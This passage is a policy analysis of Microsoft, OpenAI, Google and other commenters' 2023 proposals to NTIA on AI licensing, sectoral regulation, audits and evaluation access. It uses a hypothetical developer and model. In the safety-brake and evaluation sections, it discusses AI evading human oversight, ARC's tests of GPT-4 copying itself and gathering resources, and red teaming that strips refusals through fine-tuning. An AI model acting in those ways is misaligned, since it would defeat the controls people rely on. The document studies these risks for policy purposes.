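Microsoft took a similar position in its 16-page comment to NTIA. Goodman cites page 7 for "licensing requirements for foundation models and infrastructure providers". Torres's press summary, *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*, lists six recommendations from Microsoft: build on NIST's framework, base regulation on the layers of AI technology, create a public registry of high-risk systems, train and fund lawmakers and regulators, support research, and develop international standards. Another summary, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And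 Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*, reports that Microsoft wanted to speed up the use of impact assessments and red teaming, especially for high-risk systems.

Microsoft explained the proposals in much more detail in its May paper. It distinguished three layers of technology: the applications people use, the models behind them, and the data centres that run the models. It thought existing law was often enough for applications. For example, laws against discrimination in mortgage lending still apply when a bank uses AI. Microsoft wanted new laws for the models and data centres.

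A developer would need a licence to develop or deploy a highly capable model. Microsoft envisaged that licensees would have to:

- notify the regulator before large training runs
- carry out comprehensive risk assessments, looking for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities
- have internal and external experts test the model extensively before release
- pass several checkpoints along the way
- monitor the model after release

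The regulator would also control each deployment based on the remaining risk. Microsoft therefore wanted the law to require outside testing of these models, a requirement OpenAI did not propose.

Data centre operators would need their own licences, which would depend on cybersecurity, physical security, safety features and perhaps compliance with export controls. A developer would have to use a licensed data centre or build one that qualified. Microsoft borrowed part of this scheme from "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. In sensitive cases, the operator would check who was using the model. It might also have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

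This would fix a weakness in Anthropic's registration plan, which relied largely on developers to report themselves. If Ostrel rented ten thousand chips for three months without telling anyone, its cloud provider would alert the regulator. But Microsoft was inconsistent about which data centres it meant. In a diagram, it proposed licences for "training and deployment", while in the text it referred to data centres used for "testing or deployment". Only the version that covers training would catch Ostrel before it had a finished model.

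Microsoft repeated its support in July, promising in a statement of voluntary commitments to support the development of a licensing regime (Microsoft, 2023). In September, Smith (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that a legislative framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, which included licensing, reflected many of the principles Microsoft favoured.

### Microsoft's other requirements

Licences would cover only a few models, but Microsoft also wanted legal duties for some ordinary AI systems. It proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and city traffic. The government would define which systems were risky enough to need them. Developers would have to build in a way to disengage these systems, and operators would have to test the systems regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centres, whose operators could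 intervene if the built-in brake failed.

Microsoft anticipated the objection that an AI more capable than people might get around the brake. It answered that the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them incapable of evading human oversight in this way. That was a reasonable answer for the models of early 2023, but the tests don't establish that later models are also incapable of it. Microsoft itself gave this limitation as a reason to regulate frontier models separately.

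Microsoft's proposal on federal purchasing was more modest. An executive order would require companies that sell "critical decision systems" to federal agencies to attest that they were following NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Critical decision systems are those that can significantly affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. A new office at NIST could set the minimum standard. The President could issue the order without waiting for Congress, and companies that improved their products for the government would probably sell the improved versions to other customers.

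However, the company would vouch for itself, and Microsoft didn't propose that anyone check the claim. The NIST framework is a guide to managing risk, so two vendors could follow it and reach very different conclusions about which risks are acceptable. Microsoft had already promised to implement the framework across its own AI services, so it would have found this requirement easier to meet than many competitors would.

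Microsoft's proposed national registry would cover high-risk systems in use. Anthropic's registry would have held confidential information about training runs, but Microsoft wanted the public to be able to look up where a system was operating and what its operator had done to make it safe. It suggested following Amsterdam, which publishes plain-language descriptions of the algorithms the city itself uses. Microsoft did not make clear whether private companies would have to register their systems, so the proposal counts as conditionally supported.

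### Where the companies differed

| Proposal | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models | Conditionally supported | Required |
| Licences for computing providers | Conditionally supported | Required |
| Notice of large training runs | Conditionally supported | Required, as part of the licence |
| Outside testing before release | Left voluntary | Required, as part of the licence |
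| New regulator | No proposal in its comment | Required |
| Safety brakes for critical infrastructure | No proposal | Required |
| NIST framework | Supported, with no legal duty | Required of some federal suppliers |
| Public registry of high-risk systems | No proposal | Conditionally supported |

The companies also disagreed about when licensing should begin. OpenAI wrote of "future generations" of models, which excluded GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. Microsoft used GPT-4 as an example of the class of model that needed new rules, although it left the exact threshold for later. It proposed basing the threshold on training compute at first, then moving to a test of capabilities "in short order". If Congress had adopted Microsoft's approach in 2023, OpenAI might have needed a licence for GPT-4, which it was already selling.

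Some of the differences reflect what each company sold. Microsoft supplied software to banks, hospitals and government agencies, so it had reason to care about rules for particular uses. OpenAI mainly sold access to its own models and was content to leave those rules to existing sector regulators. Google preferred sector regulators, guided by a central agency such as NIST, to a new AI regulator.

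### The case for licensing

OpenAI pointed out that licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Failures in these industries can badly hurt people who could not check the product themselves, such as airline passengers, and compensation afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing the harm. AI can also hurt people who have never used it, for example if an AI-assisted attack disables their hospital's computers.

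*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published a month after NTIA's deadline, gave a fuller argument for regulating the most capable models. It identified three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people from misusing a deployed model, and it is hard to keep a model's capabilities from spreading.

Together these problems make it risky to wait for harm and then punish the company responsible. Ostrel may not realise that its model can write effective malware, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no specific reason to hold the model back. If a thief copies the model's weights, no court can retrieve every copy. The damage might also exceed anything Ostrel could pay. A regulator that examines the model first has at least some chance of preventing such harm. Microsoft had already encountered unexpected capabilities, reporting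 that larger models had developed some abilities that it "did not predict" and could not observe in smaller ones.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments needed standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one option for enforcement, and another was to let a supervisory authority investigate and penalise developers without requiring them to get permission in advance. The paper therefore makes a stronger case for binding rules than for licences. Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as well as universities and think tanks, so its support for the companies' ideas was not wholly independent.

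The comparison with aviation and medicines supports licences for release better than licences for training. A drug company can generally make a new compound and study it in the laboratory before it needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to test it on people. An aircraft maker can build a prototype before it has a certificate to sell the design. OpenAI's licence to "create" a model would apply earlier in development. Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because an American company needs a permit before it starts building a reactor.

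There is still good reason to intervene early with AI, because a trained model can be dangerous before its release if someone steals it or the developer's staff use it carelessly. A licence for training could at least ensure that Ostrel has adequate security before the model exists.

The comparison with drug regulation is weakest on testing. Drug regulators judge a medicine for a stated disease, using trial methods refined over decades. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, and Anthropic had just told NTIA that nobody had a robust process for evaluating one. A licensing agency in 2023 could have checked a developer's security and ensured that it ran the tests that existed, but it could not have certified a frontier model as safe with nearly as much confidence as a drug regulator has when approving a medicine.

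### Would licences protect the leaders?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a licensing agency because it thought one would probably favour large or well-financed companies. It warned that making developers get permission would probably lead to "stagnation" and to the industry capturing the regulator, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Calls For New Agency*.

Much of the cost of complying with a licensing scheme is the same for a small company as for a large one. Microsoft already had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, while a start-up with 40 employees might have to hire several more just to prepare its application. Delay also hurts a start-up more, since it may run out of money while it waits for a licence.

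The leading companies would also influence the rules. Microsoft offered to help governments define the threshold and conditions for a licence. Regulators would need that help, because few people outside the companies understood the technology. But companies tend to recommend standards they already meet. Microsoft also had an interest in the licensing of data centres, because it owned many and could expect developers without their own to become its customers. It said that other companies could qualify, and that developers should have several vendors to choose from.

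The companies replied that only the most capable models would need licences. Microsoft said it wanted to regulate a "small number" of very advanced models and leave the rest of the "rich ecosystem" alone. OpenAI wanted any new regulation scoped carefully so that everyone could still "fairly compete and innovate". Altman had told the Senate that new rules should not slow down smaller companies or open-source developers.

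This is a good answer for most start-ups, since a company that builds a legal research tool on someone else's model would never apply for a licence. It is less convincing for a company that wants to challenge OpenAI. Under OpenAI's formula, Ostrel could match the best safe model without permission but would need a licence to beat it, which is the kind of competition an incumbent has most reason to fear.

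Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that such a challenger would already have to be rich, and the licence paperwork would add little to its costs. The greater danger is that the regulator takes a year to decide, or trusts familiar companies more than new ones. Congress could reduce this risk with fixed deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal, but neither company proposed any of these.

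Licensing also had support beyond the incumbents, so their backing alone is not a reason to dismiss it. Goodman notes that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit with no frontier model to sell, proposed requiring certification of frontier models before release, with information security, safety culture and technical safety as the criteria.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity had a more general doubt and wanted NTIA to identify sustained market failures, if there were any, as a basis for government action. Customers can switch away from a chatbot that gives them bad answers, but they have much less reason to leave one that works well for them and also helps a criminal attack a stranger. The case for licensing rests on harms to people other than the customer, and in June 2023 the evidence that models could cause such harms on a large scale was still thin. That makes it easier to defend OpenAI's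 condition for licensing, that future models turn out to be dangerous.

### Could anyone enforce them?

Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) describes two practical problems. Developers who publish open-source models could hardly follow Microsoft's know-your-customer rules, because anyone can download these models and use them for almost anything. A start-up called Together had also proposed training large models on networks of unused computers, including people's laptops, which would bypass the licensed data centres.

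Open-source models pose the more serious difficulty. A licence can bind a developer before it publishes a model's weights, but afterwards nobody can monitor all the users or withdraw the model. A regulator would have to either forbid open release above some level of capability or accept that part of the scheme would not apply to openly released models. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft said which it preferred.

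The laptop network was a smaller threat to a licensing system in 2023. Chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly. Microsoft reported that each server of AI chips in its supercomputer for OpenAI had a connection of 400 gigabits per second, and home internet connections are hundreds or thousands of times slower. Volunteers might have trained a useful model over home connections, but probably not one better than GPT-4. The risk would grow as researchers learned to train good models with less computing power, and Microsoft expected such improvements to make a compute threshold unreliable.

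Microsoft acknowledged that it was "currently trivial" to move model weights from one country to another, and it wanted licensing to provide a basis for cooperation between governments with shared safety goals. Without such cooperation, a developer denied a US licence could train the same model abroad, and Americans could still download it.

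## Google, open-model developers and trade associations

Google argued in a 33-page comment that the regulators already supervising banks, hospitals and other industries should also supervise those industries' use of AI, with technical help from a central agency. The comment was longer than those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft. Goodman cites it under the name Google DeepMind, the research division Google had formed in April 2023.

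Anthropic and OpenAI wrote mainly about the most capable models. Google reminded NTIA that generative AI and large language models are only part of the field, and Torres reports that the company did not want new rules to hinder Search, Gmail, Maps or Translate, all of which use AI. Google's position was a fair response to NTIA's very broad definition of AI. It also suited Google's business, because a rule covering all AI would have applied to many more of Google's products than OpenAI's.

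### The hub-and-spoke model

Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" approach, in which a central agency such as NIST gives technical guidance and sectoral regulators apply it in the industries they know. It preferred this to a "Department of AI", according to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). Google argued that finance and health care raise different problems, and that a new agency would issue "upstream rules that are not adaptable to the diverse contexts" in which people use AI. Upstream rules, such as a requirement for a licence to train a model, bind a developer before anyone has decided what to use the model for.

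Suppose a developer sells a model to a bank, which trains it further on old loan files and uses it to score mortgage applications. Under Google's approach, NIST would publish a method for testing such models. NIST might advise lenders to compare approval rates for applicants of different races who have similar incomes and debts, but it could not make the bank use this method. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* points out that NIST has no authority to enforce rules and would need Congress to grant it.

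A legal duty to test would therefore have to come from a financial regulator. One candidate is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the federal law against discrimination in lending. If existing law gives it the power, the CFPB could require lenders to run NIST's test before they start using a model and once a year afterwards. If not, Congress would have to extend the law.

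The bank runs the test and finds that Teal approves 62% of white applicants and 48% of black applicants with similar finances. A bank examiner sees the result and asks for an explanation. If the bank has no lawful reason for the gap, the CFPB can take it to court or order it to change its practices. The bank remains responsible, although the fault may lie in the data Ostrel used to train Teal. The bank can ask Ostrel for help, but how much it gets depends mostly on their contract.

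The approach has clear advantages here. The CFPB knows what a fair comparison between two borrowers looks like, and bank regulators already have examiners with access to banks' files. A hospital that uses Teal to decide which patients a doctor should see first needs a different test, because the greatest danger there is a missed heart attack. NIST saves each regulator from working out the statistics alone.

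Regulators had also begun to apply their existing powers to AI. In April 2023 the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division jointly promised to enforce current law against discrimination by automated systems. In September the CFPB issued guidance for lenders that use AI to refuse credit. Google still favoured this approach to banking in December 2025. Manfra (2025) told a House committee on its behalf that existing ways of managing risk could cover AI, though regulators might need to clarify them.

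But even lending has more than one regulator. The CFPB supervises the largest banks' treatment of consumers, other federal agencies do so for smaller banks, and a bank's main regulator also checks whether its models are sound. If these agencies adopted different tests, Ostrel's customers would face inconsistent requirements, and NIST could only advise the agencies to agree.

Some uses of AI have no obvious sector. If Ostrel sells Teal as a companion for lonely people, neither a bank examiner nor a drug regulator is responsible for it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy, could oversee some of these uses. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, told NTIA that the commission seemed the best agency to take responsibility for AI accountability.

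Some supporters of sectoral regulators wanted strict rules. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to an "FDA for AI" on grounds similar to Google's, but she wanted every AI system certified before anyone deployed it. She thought the certification process should depend on what the system is for, and that existing agencies should assert their authority over it. Google's structure could accommodate strict duties of this kind, but regulators and Congress would determine how strict they were.

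### What Google would accept for high-risk uses

Google wanted duties to increase with the risk of how AI is used, so that a bank refusing mortgages would have more duties than a website recommending films. Torres reports that Google suggested "deployers" of high-risk systems, the organisations that use them, should provide documentation about their systems and undergo independent risk assessments.

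Both measures count as conditionally supported. Google suggested them to policymakers and accepted risk-based rules in principle, but it did not plainly ask for a law to impose them. Search Engine Journal likewise describes Google as favouring "encouraging" proportionate measures for high-risk AI. Google still went further here than OpenAI, which had not proposed mandatory independent assessments for anyone.

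The emphasis on deployers would leave much of the work to Google's customers. In the mortgage example, the bank would prepare the documents and pay the assessor. This makes sense when the risk comes from how the bank uses the model. Google would have the same duties for high-risk systems it ran itself. It also supported risk-based assessments by companies that develop AI, though its suggestion about independent assessors was about deployers.

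Google was more guarded about audits and certification. It agreed that they could provide assurance but considered them hard to carry out, partly because so many features of a system affect its risks. An auditor of Teal might have to consider the training data, the bank's own additions, the cut-off score and the staff who can overrule it. Google recommended concentrating on the main risk factors and the most likely ways a system could significantly affect society. It treated audits and certification as useful tools but didn't ask for a law to require them, so this report classifies its position as leaving them voluntary.

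This advice would make audits cheaper, but it is less useful for rare and severe harms. Discrimination is a likely harm when a bank uses a model for mortgage lending, and there is a known test for it. An auditor who looked only for the most likely problems might never check whether the same model could help someone attack the bank's computers.

This item also counts as left voluntary, because no law required the red teaming Google committed to in those months. In May 2023, Google was one of several developers, including Hugging Face and Stability AI, that agreed to a public evaluation of their models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In July, it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making promises to the White House that included red teaming.

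Google also asked policymakers to recognise that imperfect AI systems can still improve services, make them more widely available and cut costs. This is a sensible reason to compare a system with the alternative. If the bank's loan officers discriminate more than Teal does, forcing the bank to stop using Teal would hurt black applicants. The bank would have to run the same test on its officers' decisions to find out whether they do. But a model that is better on average may still be worse for one group.

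### Documentation and its trade-offs

According to Goodman, Google wanted disclosures to give a "topline indication" of how an AI system works, including the general logic and assumptions behind it. Google called it "good practice" to identify the inputs that usually influence the results most, and to mention any inputs that people would expect but the developer left out, such as gender or race. These disclosures count as voluntary because "good practice" does not mean a legal requirement.

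In the bank's case, the disclosure might explain that income, existing debt and repayment history matter most, and that the model does not use race. A model card could include much of this information. A *data card*, a similar document for a dataset, could describe where the loan files came from and whom they cover. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers then at Google had helped introduce the model card in a 2019 paper.

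Readers who learn only that the bank excluded race may feel more reassured than the evidence justifies, even if the disclosure is honest. If applicants of different races tend to live in different places, a model that uses addresses can produce much the same result as one that uses race. Readers would learn much more from the approval rates in the bank's test.

Google warned that openness and privacy have drawbacks, and Goodman lists three of the trade-offs it described. One is between *data minimisation*, the practice of collecting no more personal data than necessary, and accuracy. For example, US mortgage lenders collect data on applicants' race, but the rules generally forbid lenders to ask about it for most other consumer loans. A bank that wants to test its car loans for discrimination has to estimate race from names and addresses, which makes the test less accurate. Google also asked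 policymakers to remove barriers to accountability work, which could include legal obstacles like this one.

Another trade-off is between transparency and accuracy. A scorecard with ten inputs is easy to explain to a rejected borrower, while a model with thousands of inputs may predict defaults better but be very hard to explain. The bank can measure how much accuracy it would lose with the scorecard. On orderly records such as credit histories, simple models often do nearly as well as complex ones, so a lender should have to show that the extra complexity is worthwhile.

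Transparency can conflict with security. If a bank publishes exactly how its model detects fraud, criminals can adapt. Mastercard made a similar point to NTIA. But the bank could give the details to an examiner in confidence, so this concern is a better argument against publication than against inspection.

Mastercard thought that organisations themselves were best placed to weigh these trade-offs and document their decisions. They know their own systems best, but they also bear the burden of openness, while many of the benefits go to other people. Lending law already takes part of the decision away from banks by requiring them to tell rejected applicants the reasons, even if a less explainable model would earn the bank more. Goodman found interest among commenters in more government guidance on such choices, which NIST could provide under Google's plan.

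### Risks that arise before anyone chooses a use

The main objection to Google's plan is that a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anyone uses it in a particular sector. Teal may be able to help someone break into a hospital's network as soon as Ostrel finishes training it. The CFPB would examine how a bank uses Teal for mortgages and would have no particular reason to test whether it can help with hacking. A health regulator examining Teal as a diagnostic tool might also miss the problem, and criminals who use Teal for hacking would not submit their plans to any regulator for review.

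The Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 and Claude, told NTIA that it was not enough to check for dangerous behaviour only under the developer's intended conditions of use. OpenAI wanted a focus on safety for foundation models, whatever field they were used in. In a comment published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2023), researchers at Stanford and Princeton focused on foundation models, which they called a "paradigm shift".

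A shared model can also spread an ordinary fault. If Ostrel trained Teal on poor data about people with foreign names, banks, insurers and employers could all end up with the same problem. Each sector's regulator might discover it separately, years apart, and order its own industry to work around it. It would be much cheaper to make Ostrel fix Teal once, but perhaps none of these regulators would have the power to do so. Some might also lack the staff to trace the fault to its source, although Google wanted the government to invest in technical expertise.

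In a separate policy paper, Google argued that regulation should focus on applications of AI rather than "the science of AI itself", just as no single set of rules covers all of mathematics or biology. This argument is a good reason not to regulate every model as if it were dangerous, since most models never cause serious harm and the same technique can be used in a search engine or a weapons laboratory.

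However, the comparison with biology helps Google less than it might seem to. US rules restrict who may possess certain dangerous pathogens, whatever they plan to use them for. A laboratory that holds anthrax has duties even before it makes any product. Similarly, a government could leave most AI research alone and still regulate the few models that are dangerous in themselves.

Google's better answer is that the hub-and-spoke model could be just one part of the system. NIST could develop common tests for general-purpose models, so that sectoral regulators would not each start from nothing. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, also told *The Washington Post* that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator to license large language models. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023) reports that he thought licensing worth exploring but wanted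 the government to take a broader approach across sectors and agencies.

Walker answers most of the objection, but only by accepting the kind of upstream rule Google had criticised in its comment. He expresses conditional support at most. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) goes further and suggests a separate regulatory organisation for frontier AI.

Many commenters wanted to combine sectoral regulation with a central AI body. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, proposed that sectoral regulators deal with immediate harms while a central AI regulator built up expertise. Researchers from Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted a "meta-agency" to write baseline safety rules and help other agencies apply them. In 2024, NTIA similarly recommended that the government strengthen its ability to handle risks that cross sectors, either in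 existing agencies or in new ones. The central body might keep registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits, and oversee evaluation and certification where necessary. These tasks go well beyond technical guidance, and NIST could not perform all of them without new powers.

### Hugging Face, Stability AI and other developers

Hugging Face, a French-American company, runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. *AI Policy @🤗*, the company's summary of its comment to NTIA, stresses "documentation and transparency norms" and the need to draw on the expertise of everyone with a stake in the technology. This wording suggests that documentation would be voluntary, since norms can operate without a statute. In the comment itself, Hugging Face described its experience of making advanced AI systems available to researchers.

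Documentation is especially important for open models because a user may have no relationship with the developer. Suppose Ostrel publishes Teal's weights and the bank downloads them without signing a contract. The bank can test the model, but it cannot demand to know what Ostrel trained it on. The published model card and data card may be the only documentation the bank and its regulator get from Ostrel.

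A documentation duty would also be much easier for open developers to meet than Microsoft's know-your-customer rules, because Ostrel can describe Teal once, when it publishes the weights. Google's emphasis on deployers would suit open developers too, because the bank is responsible for its lending whether it rented the model or downloaded it.

Stability AI, which develops image generators and other open models, made a broader argument for openness to the US Senate in *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*. It argued that the public must be able to scrutinise how developers build these models, and that open models and datasets improve safety and competition. Open weights remove one of the obstacles NTIA had asked about. A university researcher can examine Teal's internal workings without Ostrel's permission, and Ostrel cannot cut off her access if she finds something embarrassing.

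Access to a model does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. Thousands of open models exist, and few researchers have the time and computing power to do so thoroughly. Publishing the weights also doesn't reveal the training data, which is why Stability AI's support for open datasets matters.

Salesforce, which sells business software with AI features, concentrated on the people who use AI products. Torres reports that it wanted chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine, and products that simulate a real person to have that person's consent or carry a clear label. It also favoured mandatory human intervention in significant decisions. These requests sound more like legal duties than most of Google's, and Salesforce wrote that regulation had "a critical role" in protecting people. Like Google, it thought the strictest duties should apply to high-risk uses, but it also wanted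 AI rules to be largely consistent across sectors.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, was more satisfied with existing law. It told NTIA that many industries had used AI for years and that some current rules already accounted for it. Rules on lending and hiring do, but existing rules account much less for risks such as a new model that can write malware.

### The trade associations' case for voluntary measures

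Goodman names the US Chamber of Commerce, Business Roundtable, the Consumer Technology Association and the Developers Alliance among the commenters who thought voluntary assessment was enough. The US Chamber of Commerce (2023) wanted risk-based policy that would fill gaps in existing law. Business Roundtable (2023) represents more than 200 chief executives, whose companies support one in four American jobs. It asked policymakers to reward good-faith efforts by industry and to "encourage self-assessments by internal teams".

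The trade associations represented many companies that buy AI as well as some that build it. A bank in Business Roundtable, for example, would gain little from a rule that applied only to companies that use AI, as it does. Google and the trade associations therefore agreed that measures should match the risk, but Google was more willing to accept independent assessment of the riskiest uses.

The best practical argument for self-assessment is that a company's own staff know its systems and can start work immediately. Outside auditors were scarce in 2023 and had few agreed standards. Employees may also be more candid in a private review than in one that a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer might read. For the same reason, Business Roundtable and others favoured *regulatory sandboxes*, which let a company test a product or a way of complying under agreed conditions with less risk of a penalty.

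In *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that regulators who concentrate on the worst cases treat new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent". It warned that licensing before release would delay the benefits of AI, such as better health and fewer accidents, or deny them to Americans altogether. Such delays can do real harm, for example if approval takes a year for a tool that would catch cancers doctors miss.

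This is a good argument against long approval processes, but it does little to show that assessments should be voluntary. Congress could require the bank to commission an audit every year without making it wait for anyone's permission. PwC, an accounting firm, suggested a lighter rule, under which companies would have to disclose any outside assurance they had obtained or say they had none. PwC sells assurance and would have profited from the demand for it, but the rule would still give customers useful information at little cost to companies that chose not to have an audit.

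Self-assessment is weakest when the people at risk are not the company's customers or cannot see what went wrong. A rejected mortgage applicant usually cannot know that Teal scored her lower than a similar white applicant. The bank loses little if she goes elsewhere, and its internal review helps her only if the bank acts on it. The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that any system relying on voluntary compliance would fail. They also distrusted mandatory schemes based on internal audits, because these would leave industry in charge of the key decisions.

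Other associations' positions were closer to Google's. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2023) wanted the government to match its policies to the risks of each AI system. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, which represents banks and investment firms, wanted audits to focus on high-risk uses such as hiring, lending, insurance and university admissions. It was also willing to let sectoral regulators add specific requirements "as needed" on how firms manage the risks of AI they buy. Its members already had regulators, so they had less to fear from Google's plan than from a new agency with its own rules.

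The Chamber and Business Roundtable favoured voluntary AI assessments, but both wanted Congress to pass a federal privacy law. Goodman cites Google among the many commenters who considered such a law necessary or important for trustworthy AI. Business Roundtable argued that a single law would align compliance across the country. Companies already faced a growing number of state privacy laws, so a federal law that replaced them could reduce companies' obligations as well as protect the public.

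## Could outside testing be made a legal duty in 2023?

Several commenters thought it was too soon to require outside checks of AI. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, called mandatory independent audits premature, and Databricks, which sells data and AI software, considered the audit ecosystem "not mature enough" to support them. Goodman lists both among the objections to required evaluations. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted the law to require outside red teaming before release. But it also told NTIA frankly how weak the available tests were, and opponents could have used most of that account to argue against its proposal.

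### The tests

Anthropic described four types of model evaluation and found problems with all of them.

Multiple-choice tests are the most familiar. One of them, BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), measures social bias across nine attributes, including race, gender identity and religion. A typical item mentions an old man and a young man without indicating which of them struggles with his phone, and tests whether the model picks the old man anyway. Anthropic objected that people don't generally ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so a good score may reveal little about how a model treats its users. Tests also varied in quality, and BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests from many contributors, included both good and poor ones.

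BBQ took seven PhD students and a professor six months, or about 2.5 person-years. But there was still no working public implementation, so each developer had to program the test from scratch. Two companies reporting BBQ scores might therefore have run slightly different tests.

Building BBQ was a lot of work for a university group, but it was cheap by the industry's standards. At $200,000 per person-year, it would have cost half a million dollars, while Anthropic estimated that the computing behind an advanced model's weights cost tens of millions or more. A government could have paid for twenty such benchmarks. The cost is therefore a better argument for public funding, which Anthropic wanted, than for leaving tests voluntary. A bigger problem than cost was that BBQ covered only one kind of harm, and researchers had barely begun to develop tests for the dangers that most worried Anthropic,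 such as deception and autonomy.

Anthropic's second category was auditing by third parties. One example was Stanford's HELM project, which ran many models through the same tests so that people could compare them. But Claude and GPT-4 respond best to different styles of prompt, so a model may score low only because the prompt suited another model better. If the auditor adapts the prompts to each model, the comparison becomes less uniform. Anthropic's other example was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was looking for catastrophic risks and still building its standards and tools.

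People can also test a model directly. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to compare answers from different models and turned their preferences into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. It admitted that helpfulness and harmlessness, which these scores measured, might not be the best qualities to test for. It also used red teaming, but warned that failing to extract dangerous information does not prove that a model is safe.

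Suppose one attempt in a thousand gets hacking help out of Ostrel's model, Teal. If twenty red teamers make thirty independent attempts each, the chance that all 600 fail is 0.999^600, or about 55%, so Ostrel would be more likely than not to get a clean report. But after release, a million similar attempts would succeed about a thousand times.

The last type uses AI models to write or score the tests. Anthropic had used a language model to write true-or-false statements about traits such as a desire for power, and human checkers agreed 90–100% of the time that the statements tested the intended trait. Automated scoring could be much less reliable. RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how easily a model produces toxic language, relied on a classifier that often flagged harmless text as toxic, including text in African American Vernacular English. If a law had required a low score on this test,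 Ostrel could have complied by making Teal avoid that dialect.

Anthropic said that many people outside the labs overestimated how mature evaluation was and assumed that precise tests existed for whatever policymakers cared about. Many off-the-shelf tests had no scientific validation and needed extra work before they would run. Anthropic wanted the government to survey existing evaluations and establish which were valid, and for what purpose. Congress would have needed a survey like this before it could write any particular test into law.

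OpenAI said less about specific tests and more about what an assessment should cover. An assessor might examine one deployment, a model at a single moment, or a company's governance and risk management, and these can give very different results. Ostrel could have an excellent risk committee and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI also thought that different stakeholders would need to help set the expectations for an assessment. The Center for Democracy & Technology illustrated the difficulty for NTIA with bias audits, in which the auditor has to make a value judgement about how much difference between racial groups is acceptable.

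These problems rule out some legal duties but not others. A law that forbids Ostrel to release Teal until it passes a test needs a valid test and a defensible pass mark, and in 2023 neither existed for most severe risks. A law that requires Ostrel to let outsiders test Teal and report what they find needs much less, because even a mediocre test can reveal a serious fault. Anthropic's red-teaming mandate, taken by itself, was of the second kind, though it still required testers with enough access to find something.

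### Access

An outside tester could start with the access any customer has, sending prompts to the model and reading its answers. Anthropic considered this insufficient for highly capable models. Teal may refuse 98% of requests for hacking help because Ostrel trained it to. A tester with a customer account mostly measures those refusals and learns much less about whether Teal could hack into a network if it stopped refusing.

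She can find out more by *fine-tuning* the model, or training it further on a small set of examples. Anthropic gave two reasons for allowing this. Models can often do complex new tasks after fine-tuning on data about those tasks, so a test of the original model may underestimate its abilities. A criminal might also fine-tune the model, and the auditor needs to know what the resulting model could do. If she trains Teal on a few hundred worked examples of hacking and it then breaks into a practice network, Ostrel's refusal rate is much less reassuring.

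The auditor can do this through a fine-tuning API. She sends her examples to Ostrel, which adjusts the model on its own computers and lets her use the result without giving her a copy of the weights. Anthropic was building such a service for ARC.

Direct access to the weights would allow more tests, particularly ones that look inside the model for signs of what it is doing. But Anthropic wrote that it could not keep the weights secure "if external companies are regularly accessing them". *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that developers may have reason to keep the weights even from some of their own employees, and that national security has become another argument for secrecy. Every additional auditor with a copy gives thieves another target, and a leak of Teal could do more harm than the faults the audit was meant to find.

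ARC wanted auditors to have the resources to simulate the access a malicious actor would have after stealing a model's architecture and parameters, according to NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024). This standard is demanding, but it follows from the developers' own fears. If Anthropic believed that someone might steal its weights, auditors needed to test what a thief could do with them without the safety filters. Because ARC asked for simulated access, a fine-tuning API with the filters switched off might be close enough. It would still understate the danger somewhat, since a thief could spend a year on the model and an auditor might have three weeks.

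ARC's own work in early 2023 fell well short of this. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and found the early versions it was given ineffective at these tasks. But OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which was better at solving problems. ARC's finding is therefore weaker evidence about the model OpenAI released than about the versions ARC tested.

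Other commenters suggested ways for developers to disclose more information without handing over everything. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, proposed "structured transparency", in which auditors get answers to specific questions without seeing the underlying data or weights. For example, an auditor could learn whether Ostrel trained Teal on a particular set of medical records without reading the records. This works best when the auditor already knows what to ask, which red teamers often do not, because they find interesting problems while looking for something else.

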